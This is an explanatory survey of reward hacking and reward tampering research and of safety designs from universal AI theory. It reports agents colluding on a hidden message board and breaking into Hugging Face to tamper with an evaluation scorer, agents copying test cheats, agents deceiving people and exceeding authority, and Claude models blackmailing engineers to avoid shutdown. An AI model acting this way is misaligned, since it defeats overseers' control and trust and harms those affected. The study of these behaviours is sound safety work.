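Africa and Ting tested their proof about tampering on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model answered a question and then graded its own answer. In one version of the experiment, that grade was the reward.

When Llama summarized news articles and its own grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. A copy that received its reward from an outside measure reached about 0.20 on both. Models overrated their summaries by 0.92 when their grade was the reward and by about 0.55 when it had no effect on the reward, so control of the reward explains only part of the inflation.

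A model that gives itself high grades may be wireheading, or it may just have a habit of writing high numbers, since training reinforced high grades directly. To tell which, experimenters could stop the training, announce that the reward is now 1 minus the grade, and show the model its recent rewards. The model would switch to giving itself 0 if it pursued reward, but would keep giving itself 1 if it only had the habit.

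A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. The goal they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

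The agents' interest in the scorer resembles Cohen's prediction that an advanced agent would investigate where its reward comes from. But agents also recruited others to deliberately end their own runs so that the group could learn how the scorer responded, which fits poorly with reward maximization. AIXI would agree to this only if it expected more reward as a result. The agents may have shared an aim of beating the evaluation, or carried over a habit of cooperating from their training.

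A single incident has no control group, and the reasons an agent writes down may leave out its real ones. Researchers could repeat the evaluation inside a closed simulation and give some agents a full description of the scorer beforehand. If agents break in mainly to get that information, those who already have it should try to break in much less often.

Cohen's argument also predicts that a capable enough agent would seek lasting control. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Cohen would expect this of agents too weak to take over, but one would also expect it of agents that want only to complete their current task.

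### Copying another agent's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied how cheating passes from one agent to another. Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or stop and report the problem. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. The models had fixed parameters and received no reward, so the nearest equivalent to a reward was a label marking a submission as "accepted" by the system.

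Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In one experiment, telling agents in one added sentence that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. After agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

The effect of the added sentence looks like the pursuit of approval, because the sentence contained information about scoring but no example to copy. Other results suggest that agents copy each other. In networks of 256 agents where no submission carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

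A model that copies a rejected cheat may still be seeking reward. Correct code always failed the faulty test, so a model that wanted acceptance may have thought that copying the cheat could do no worse. But when Vaid added a note to the record that the test was faulty, another model, gpt-4.1, copied the cheat 44% of the time, down from 86%. The cheat was still marked as accepted, so gpt-4.1 was responding to more than the score.

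Vaid suggests that agents learn from an accepted cheat both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. A further experiment could show agents a record in which reports of the faulty test were accepted and cheats were not. Agents seeking acceptance would start reporting the test, while agents that copied whatever code they saw would continue to cheat.

The tendency to cheat carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and 32% if it had not. Seeing a cheat accepted mostly affected behavior within that conversation and did not give the model a lasting goal.

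Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Habits that do not adapt

A habit should persist even when it no longer helps. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models hard software problems in an environment where no answers could leak. Nearly all the models still searched for leaked answers, for example in the project's history. Gui calls this a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where answers did leak.

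The searching could also be rational. A model cannot know beforehand that there is nothing to find, and looking has little downside. Increasing the downside would help to distinguish the explanations. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes a test in which a model plays for points and can cheat or buy a legitimate hint. The experimenters vary the hint's price. The most capable models responded somewhat rationally to the price, which they would not do if they were acting from a fixed habit.

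Everyday use provides some evidence against reward seeking. The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". It reports that it is easy to convince Anthropic's Opus models that a user dislikes having work made to look more successful than it is, but nearly impossible to make them stop doing this. A model trying to please the user, or to please a judge who cared about the user's satisfaction, would stop. The post accepts Højmark and colleagues' evidence that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, and argues that their behavior depends on context. A model could pursue reward in tasks that resemble its training and follow reflexes elsewhere.

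Training can also fail to produce effective reward seeking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models on simple text-based grid puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. Models often earned a high visible reward but failed on the hidden score. Further reinforcement learning did not correct this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a fairly successful strategy before ever trying the safe one.

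EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models extended cheating to new coding problems much more readily than Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

### What models have read about AI

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told it about ways to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly all the time. They also scored worse on tests that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

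Some copies went through the same training with an added instruction saying that reward hacking counted as aligned behavior in this case. They also learned to cheat, but they behaved about as well on the other tests as models that had never cheated.

This result is hard to explain by reward maximization, because both groups earned reward by cheating and differed in what the instruction made cheating mean. A likelier explanation is that the model had learned from text to associate cheating with bad character, so when it cheats against instructions, it comes to act like the kind of AI that would. o3 showed no such character, but successful cheating was rare in the part of its training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied.

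The same explanation is harder to use for prevention. Jose and Stastny trained other copies beforehand on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. Their outputs favored reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after learning to cheat, these copies had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents. Another group's replication found no benefit from the added instruction, so the protective effect may depend on the model or the training environment.

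In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A theory based only on the rewards a model received would not predict these differences.

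*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how well alignment training carries over to new situations. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and including the ethical reasoning behind those responses cut it to 3%. A small set of examples in which the AI advised users on their own dilemmas worked as well as a set about 28 times larger that resembled the test. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, adds that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

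A narrow habit of refusing blackmail cannot explain why advice about other people's problems helped. The models may have acquired values that apply broadly, learned to act like the AI in their training text, or worked out what Anthropic's graders approve of. Any of these would produce a perfect score. Højmark and colleagues' method could help test the third explanation. Researchers would train one copy of Claude on documents saying that the grader rewards blackmail while Anthropic forbids it, and another on documents saying the reverse. If both copies still refused, reward seeking would be a poor explanation of their good behavior. The late o3 checkpoint did not keep its promises under the equivalent test.

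## Safety designs from universal AI research

Most of the training methods tested in these experiments change what a model reads or what it is rewarded for. Researchers in the universal AI school usually start instead by assuming an agent that is very good at pursuing its objective, then look for an objective, a source of feedback or a physical arrangement that would keep that agent safe.

### Corrupted reward

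*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the true reward, which reflects what its designers wanted. In one example, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. In a hypothetical example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

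Observed rewards may not reveal the true reward, which limits the obvious remedy of building an agent that pursues the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it. Suppose such a robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 when it bakes a cake. Either its sensor works and its owners want it in the shower, or the sensor reverses every reward and they want cakes. Both explanations fit everything the robot will ever observe. If it spends 70 of its 100 steps in the shower and the rest baking, it earns a true reward of 70 if the sensor works and 30 if the sensor is reversed, and no other way of dividing its time guarantees more than 50.

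Everitt and colleagues proved a general version in terms of regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew the facts from the start. If any combination of true reward and corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Everitt and colleagues also constructed cases in which an ordinary reward maximizer and an agent that wants the true reward both do almost as badly as possible, even though the environment has no traps, many rewarding states and a limit on how many states are corrupt. With 100 states that might be corrupt, each agent can lose 0.99 per step. An agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a corrupt state's high reward.

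Richer feedback can break this circularity. Everitt and colleagues use the term "decoupled reinforcement learning" for settings where an agent in one state can learn about the reward of another. The table shows their example with two states, A and B, at most one of which is corrupt.

| | Learned while in A | Learned while in B | True rewards still possible for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | A is worth 0 | B is worth 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |
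| Decoupled feedback | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | A is worth 0, B is worth 1 | 0 and 1 |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if it gets information about that state from one place known to be safe, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. If at most three places are corrupt, seven are enough, because the uncorrupted ones are always a majority. The house robot, for example, could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any true reward.

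This works when the fault depends on where the agent is, as with a wet sensor. It fails if the person in the kitchen is mistaken and repeats the same opinion everywhere. An agent that can take over many channels could also exceed any limit on the number of corrupt places, and Cohen's argument is about such agents.

When richer feedback is unavailable, the agent can optimize less hard. Everitt and colleagues adopt Jessica Taylor's idea of a quantilizing agent, which picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If 1 of 1,000 states is corrupt and the threshold is 0.968, the assumption about rewarding states implies that at least 32 states qualify. The agent then has at most about a 3% chance of choosing the corrupt one, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

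If 10% of the states were corrupt, the same formula would allow a regret of up to 0.53. The calculation also assumes that the agent can stay in whichever state it picks. If it has to keep moving, choosing at random among high-reward plans may not help, since many of them could collect their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a version that spreads its choices over different sources of reward, but it has to evaluate every fixed policy first. They left a practical approximation to later research.

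### Tampering with the reward function

An agent can also change the program that computes its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyze this in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its objective, but such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists.

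The running example is a grid with rocks and diamonds that the agent can push into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whatever reward the program will give | Sets the program to reward both, then collects both |
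| Current function, foresees changes | Reward by the present program, knowing its later self may follow another | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | Reward by the present program, as if it would always follow that one | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up collecting diamonds |
| Direct learner | What the user wants, which it has to learn | Visits the user at once, then collects diamonds |

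The second agent judges the future by its current goal, the same rule that stopped the chess-playing agent from replacing its utility function. That rule prevents tampering, but here it also protects the designers' mistake from correction. The third agent accepts the correction because its plans ignore later changes to its goal. For the same reason, it would do nothing to protect a correct reward program from an accident.

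The direct learner plans for corrections, and its only possible reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get such feedback. The agent also needs a correct account of how feedback relates to what people want, which the designers must supply because the agent never observes the true reward. If that account is wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction it should accept.

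The agent could instead maximize the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. Its real actions can't affect what would have happened under that policy, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user.

These conclusions assume that the causal effects omitted from the diagrams do not exist. For example, they assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's behavior. If other agents could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The designs above also leave the agent able to tamper with the program's inputs, as in the delusion box. Everitt and colleagues treat that as a separate problem and argue that combining these designs with further design principles can remove the incentives to tamper with the program and its inputs.

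### Safe interruptibility

The design of the agent that ignores changes to its goal is adapted from an idea by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. In 2016, they looked for learning methods that would let people interrupt an agent without the agent learning to avoid interruption.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for each trip down a corridor, but an operator stops half of the trips midway, and those earn nothing. A detour out of the operator's reach earns 0.8. A robot that averages its results values the corridor at 0.5 and learns to take the detour. AIXI would do the same, because its formula treats the operator as part of the environment.

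SARSA, a standard learning method, updates its estimate for an action using the action that actually came next, even if that was a forced stop. Q-learning, another standard method, uses the best action that was available next. From the middle of the corridor, the best action is to continue, which earns 1, so Q-learning values the corridor at 1. The robot therefore keeps using the corridor however often the operator stops it.

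Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it acts optimally for a modified environment without interruptions. Everitt and colleagues note that this definition does not specify how the agent's incentives are affected. The causal analysis partly explains the effect. An agent that plans as if it will stay in control has no reason to influence later changes to its reward function, but it also has no reason to keep the stop button working. For example, a robot might cut the button's cable if its shortest route ran over the cable.

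### A myopic agent in a sealed room

Cohen's designs address the danger that an agent would take over the world to secure its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent that maximizes only the reward of the current episode. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who exchanges text with it and enters its rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are 0.

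BoMAI could persuade the operator to act in the outside world, but by then it would have received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Influencing the outside world therefore can't increase that reward, however intelligent BoMAI is.

BoMAI still has to believe that events outside cannot change an episode's reward after the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues consider a model in which the reward for an episode is whatever number the computer's memory eventually holds. If BoMAI believed this model, it might trick the operator into starting a process outside that later alters the memory. As with the proximal model in the camera example, ordinary experience could not rule this model out.

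The proposed solution is a prior that penalizes the memory a model uses during an episode. A model that predicts the episode's reward from events in the room alone can wait until the episode ends to compute what happened outside. A model in which outside events affect that reward has to simulate the room and the outside world at the same time, which takes more memory. If each additional memory cell halves a model's weight and simulating the outside world takes 100 more cells, the model's weight falls by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>.

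Cohen and colleagues proved that a severe enough penalty on memory use makes it as likely as desired that BoMAI will eventually use only harmless models. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than the true one. Their evidence for this assumption is modest. Among successful programs on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, memory use grew with the size of the environment.

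BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when BoMAI expects to gain enough information. It eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the mentor's share of episodes falls toward zero.

The theorem's safety guarantee holds only eventually. For the earlier period, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that BoMAI would learn that an open door means no more reward long before it knew enough to plan anything outside. The theorem also doesn't make BoMAI honest, because BoMAI has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. To become a better judge, the operator could use the next episode to ask for the strongest objections to an answer.

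BoMAI might also threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator rewards it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that such a threat would be credible, since the operator could prevent the harm by doing nothing after leaving. But the operator would have to recognize which actions would serve the threat. The design also gives up much of what developers want from AI, because an agent confined to a room for one episode cannot spend weeks managing a project in the outside world.

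### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can act outside a sealed room. The agent selects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold, β. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and prefers the plan with the highest score.

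Suppose the agent has three models and can either continue its usual work or try something nobody has done before. Model 3 matches Model 1 except that the new action ends all reward.

| | Probability | Reward for usual work | Reward for new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Model 3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.575 | 0.83 |
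| Worst case, β = 0.90 | | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Worst case, β = 0.96 | | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward picks the new action. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.90 also picks it, because Models 1 and 2 already account for 95% of its beliefs. Raising β to 0.96 makes the agent consider Model 3 as well, so it continues its usual work.

More experience of the usual work cannot rule out Model 3 without also ruling out Model 1, because the two make the same predictions until someone tries the new action. Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is based on this. For every event that a simple enough program can detect, the hypothesis class contains a model identical to the true world except that the event ends all reward. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps that model among those it considers, and so avoids being the first to cause the event. The designers do not have to describe the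 event or even think of it.

The probability that the agent breaks this rule is at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's initial weight. If Model 1 is the true world, the copy has a weight of 0.05, so a β of 0.9995 limits the risk to 1%. In a realistic hypothesis class, the copy's weight would be tiny, so β would have to be extremely close to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting a mentor act for a long time first, since experience could raise the weight of the true world and its copies.

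Leike and Hutter's bad priors stop AIXI from exploring in the same way. Cohen and Hutter use this flaw as a safeguard and rely on the mentor to make up for the lost exploration. The agent asks for help when every plan has a worst case of 0, or when a guess at the mentor's likely reward exceeds its own worst case by a random margin. Its requests become rarer over time, and in the long run it earns at least as much as the mentor would. It can also earn more. For example, if the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, the agent learns to favor the first.

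Cohen defended this result in forum posts collected in *All of Michael_Cohen's Comments + Replies*. He conceded that the agent is intractable, might need an enormously long training period and must include the true world among its hypotheses, but he called these computer science problems, not philosophical ones. Rubi Hudson objected that the system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. The theorem requires only that the mentor avoid causing the disaster, and people avoid many disasters they could not describe because causing them would take a long and peculiar series of steps.

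A harder problem is that the theorem applies to good unprecedented events, such as curing a disease for the first time, as well as bad ones. A β high enough to prevent complicated disasters would also prevent many simple improvements unless the mentor made them first.

### Imitation that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies similar caution to an agent with no reward. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of a human demonstrator. Its probability of taking an action is the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator.

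If one model predicts that the demonstrator turns left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another predicts 50% for each, the imitator turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30%, and asks for help the remaining 20%. It never takes an action on its own if any plausible model rules that action out.

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of the agent's taste. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of requests, and no client quit.

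They also proved that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help less and less often, and that events the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause remain unlikely when the imitator acts. Earlier theory assumed environments that restart, like a driving simulator that supplies a new car after each crash. This proof covers an imitator that cannot start over.

The guarantees are numerically weak. One theorem limits the sum, over all steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. If all half-million models start with equal weight, the limit for the restaurant example is about 10<sup>50</sup>, although the sum could not exceed 32,768 even if the imitator asked at every step. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a tighter limit is possible. They also accept that the theorems rely on an often unrealistic assumption, that one of the models is exactly right about the demonstrator.

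### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Developers who train a language model for reward often limit how far it can move from a base model that imitates human text. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Here π is the trained agent's policy and β now stands for the base policy. If the agent always does something that the base policy does one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the base policy would never do it, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules it out.

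This would be a strong safeguard if the base policy were a trustworthy person. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and three coauthors proved that it can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian model of that person. For every hypothesis about how the person behaves, a slightly longer one predicts the same behavior until some unprecedented event, and reward-maximizing behavior afterward. Because the event has not happened yet, the person's past behavior fits both hypotheses equally well.

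If the extra clause takes 30 bits, the imitator gives that hypothesis about one billionth of the weight it gives the original. The agent can wait for the event and then act on the longer hypothesis for a total penalty of about 21 nats, however long it continues. Adding a clause about an unprecedented event makes the pessimistic agent careful, because that agent plans for the worst case, but it lets a reward maximizer do what the person never would.

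More data barely helps, because unprecedented events keep occurring. The simplest ones stop being unprecedented once they happen, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and his coauthors looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the original model playing the student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and agents received more reward for higher scores. Each agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

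The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for many replies. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it at the start to establish the silence, and continuing the silence then used very little. With 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in about 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat teacher in about 85%.

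A budget of 10 nats corresponds to behavior that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and his coauthors doubted that real teachers stay silent even that often when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". The agent therefore probably differed more from real people than from the base model that imitates them.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple pattern that the base model could not rule out. However, the theorem's policies are simple because they maximize reward, while silence was simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not a Bayesian imitator, and the resulting teacher was rude but not dangerous.

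The proposed remedy replaces the base model with the imitator that asks for help. If the true demonstrator is among its plausible models, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. The agent must sometimes stop and ask for help, and the limit could hold back some superhuman abilities. Cohen and his coauthors left open the question of how to build a practical version.

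### Which guarantees survive approximation

*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* suggests ways to apply these ideas to neural networks. Developers could train a network only on short-term feedback to make it myopic, and use several expert models to detect unfamiliar situations in which it should be pessimistic. Wyeth, who wrote the post, expects theorems about AIXI to hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all. He hopes to transfer guarantees that tolerate moderate errors, and thinks such errors would probably ruin an attempt to specify human values exactly. He therefore has more confidence in systems that do limited damage while repeatedly asking people to clarify their goals.

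The results on corrupted reward need the least adaptation to apply to systems other than AIXI. The impossibility theorem does not use a universal prior, and it applies to any learner that has no information about its reward beyond the signal it receives. The majority vote works for any system that counts the votes correctly, as long as the number of corrupt places stays within the assumed limit.

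The causal results apply to a trained system only if it pursues the objective in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a different goal. BoMAI's locked room is less exposed to this problem because it contains any system that cannot get a message out, whatever the system's goal. But the argument that BoMAI would have no incentive to influence the outside world requires its objective to cover only the current episode, and short training episodes do not guarantee that a network will learn such an objective.

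Pessimism can fail if the approximation omits a crucial hypothesis. Without Model 3, the agent in the example would choose the new action at every level of β. Several networks trained on the same data could all share this omission, and their agreement would then look like evidence of safety. Cohen and his coauthors think that a group of models might help to approximate the cautious imitator, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse such a group without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses.

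Small errors matter even when no hypothesis is missing. An exact imitator gives zero probability to an action the demonstrator would never take, so any finite KL limit rules that action out. If an approximate imitator instead gives it a probability of one in a million, an agent with a KL limit of 20 nats can take the action with certainty, because doing so uses about 14 nats.

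## What universal AI researchers have said about the danger

Universal AI researchers have published far more about how to make a superintelligent agent safe than about how likely one is to cause a disaster. Shane Legg and Jan Leike have each given a wide range for that probability. Hutter, Orseau, Cohen and Wyeth have mostly explained what could go wrong, and they disagree about that too.

### Estimates of the risk

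Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (USI, 2008), on AIXI, and the defence notice lists Hutter as his adviser. Legg ends it by writing that a superintelligent machine would come close to "something approaching absolute power", and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring great prosperity. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers, later attributed the phrase to interviews. Legg later cofounded the AI company DeepMind.

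In a 2011 questionnaire on LessWrong, Legg was asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. He thought that humans would probably go extinct eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but he distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within about a year of human-level AI. He put the probability of the latter at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

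That range applies only if people build AI badly. If the chance of that were 50%, and well-built AI posed no risk, the overall chance of extinction would be between 2.5% and 25%. Legg thought prolonged suffering quite unlikely, because he expected a machine that decided to get rid of people to do so efficiently. He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

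Legg also gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a forecast he told TIME he had first made many years earlier. He recalled raising the risks of such AI to see how people reacted, at a time when many found the subject "completely bonkers". In May 2023, he signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

Leike moved from AIXI theory to neural networks. In July 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever started a team at OpenAI that aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. That year, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe between 10% and 90%, an estimate that does not follow from any theorem about AIXI. He resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic to continue his work on alignment. His later research concerns how people can supervise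 trained systems whose work they cannot easily check.

Hutter has described the danger as serious without giving a probability. His abstract for a $276,000 grant, *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), suggests that controlling a superintelligent agent might pose the century's most significant existential risk. The funder works on such risks, so an applicant had reason to emphasize them. Cohen concludes that a catastrophe is likely if his six assumptions about advanced agents hold, so he does not estimate the overall risk either.

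### Different accounts of the cause

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) traced the danger to competition. He imagined a society of intelligent programs with limited computing resources. Programs that sought more resources would tend to get them and spread, whatever goals their designers first chose. If 1% of the programs seek resources and their number grows by 10% per generation, while the number of other programs stays constant, the resource seekers make up more than 99% of the society after 100 generations.

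Hutter expected people to lose control as AI programs built their own successors. He also expected competition among them to favor greater intelligence, so that their society would approach one made up of AIXIs, limited only by their computing power. Safety designs that constrain a single agent do not address this process, since agents without the constraints could outcompete the safe ones.

The threat to people depends on how the society grows. If it turned a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers, people outside could watch from a safe distance, but they would soon not understand what they saw. If it kept converting more matter, they would have to compete with it for resources and lose. They might flee for a while, but Hutter thought the expansion would eventually overtake them.

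The first case is less reassuring than it looks, because the society could eventually get more computing power only by expanding. Hutter expects the programs to use up whatever resources they have, and he expects improvement to stop once the matter has become the best computer that physics allows.

Orseau was more concerned with security. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he predicted that advanced AI systems would face a huge number of attempts to break into and modify them. An agent might not notice that someone had edited its memory, and AIXI's theory assumes that nobody can edit it. He also called approximating AIXI a very plausible route to general AI, which would make the theory's omissions a practical problem.

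Orseau still favored knowledge-seeking agents, since an agent cannot fake knowledge the way it can fake reward, but he acknowledged that his first such agent could mistake noise for information and watch television static forever. He was then working with Hutter and Tor Lattimore to finish a design meant to correct this.

By 2024, Hutter treated control of the reward signal as a central safety problem. In a keynote transcribed in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, he compared agents that wirehead, or tamper with their rewards, to people who take drugs. He had once used the same comparison to explain why AIXI would probably not tamper with its rewards. According to the forum member who posted the talk, he cited a theorem that an unconstrained agent would inevitably wirehead, and invited students to prove or disprove that such an agent would go on preserving itself and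 acquiring power.

The forum member hoped that such an agent would instead settle into a simple loop of self-reward that used almost no resources. Cohen's argument about the camera gives a reason to doubt this, because the agent could keep using resources to make its reward more secure.

The researchers also differ over remedies. In an October 2023 podcast interview, Legg argued that trying to contain a very capable system was probably not a winning strategy, and that developers would have to make it ethical from the start. Cohen's designs rely on limits such as a sealed room or a short horizon. Wyeth writes in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that studying AIXI leads him to think less about giving a system the right values and more about controlling it. Legg and Wyeth both specialized in AIXI, so studying the theory evidently does not lead researchers to the same remedy.

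### What Hutter conceded to Yudkowsky

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky about tool AI, Yudkowsky praised Hutter for defining his agent precisely enough to recognize its dangers. Yudkowsky wrote that Hutter had realized, after some discussion with people from the Singularity Institute, that "AIXI would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button".

A LessWrong commenter who knew Hutter slightly thought this was out of character and asked him about it. Hutter replied, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." He referred the commenter to *Can Intelligence Explode?*, which had appeared a few months before Yudkowsky's reply.

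The commenter had also asked Carl Shulman, who had helped with Yudkowsky's reply and had made a similar remark about AIXI's "originators". Shulman remembered overhearing a conversation at a Singularity Summit with Jürgen Schmidhuber, the co-adviser on Legg's thesis, who first resisted Yudkowsky's argument and later agreed. Shulman's memory therefore does not support the claim about Hutter.

Yudkowsky told the commenter to publish the correspondence. He said he might have misremembered, but also that Hutter tended to "unconvince himself of things" and need convincing again. He recalled fairly strongly that Hutter had responded to the concern by inventing a variant of AIXI, which Yudkowsky called the Azathoth Equation. This agent would discount future rewards so steeply that it would stay in its box pressing its button unless it expected a disturbance in the next five seconds.

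For example, if each second of delay halved a reward's value, a reward five seconds away would count for 1/32 as much as an immediate one, and a threat an hour away would count for almost nothing. The idea resembles the myopic agents that Cohen and Hutter later designed. If Hutter did propose it, he probably took the concern seriously, but Yudkowsky offered no written record of the equation. Yudkowsky suggested that he and Hutter record a public conversation to settle their views.

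Hutter's publications from before the dispute support his denial. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, he again doubted, as he had in his 2005 book, that AIXI would hack its reward, and he left open whether pure reward maximizers would be "egoists, psychopaths, and/or killers" or friendly. A commenter who had watched a 2010 talk reported that Hutter claimed he could prove that AIXI would not wirehead in some cases, but not in all.

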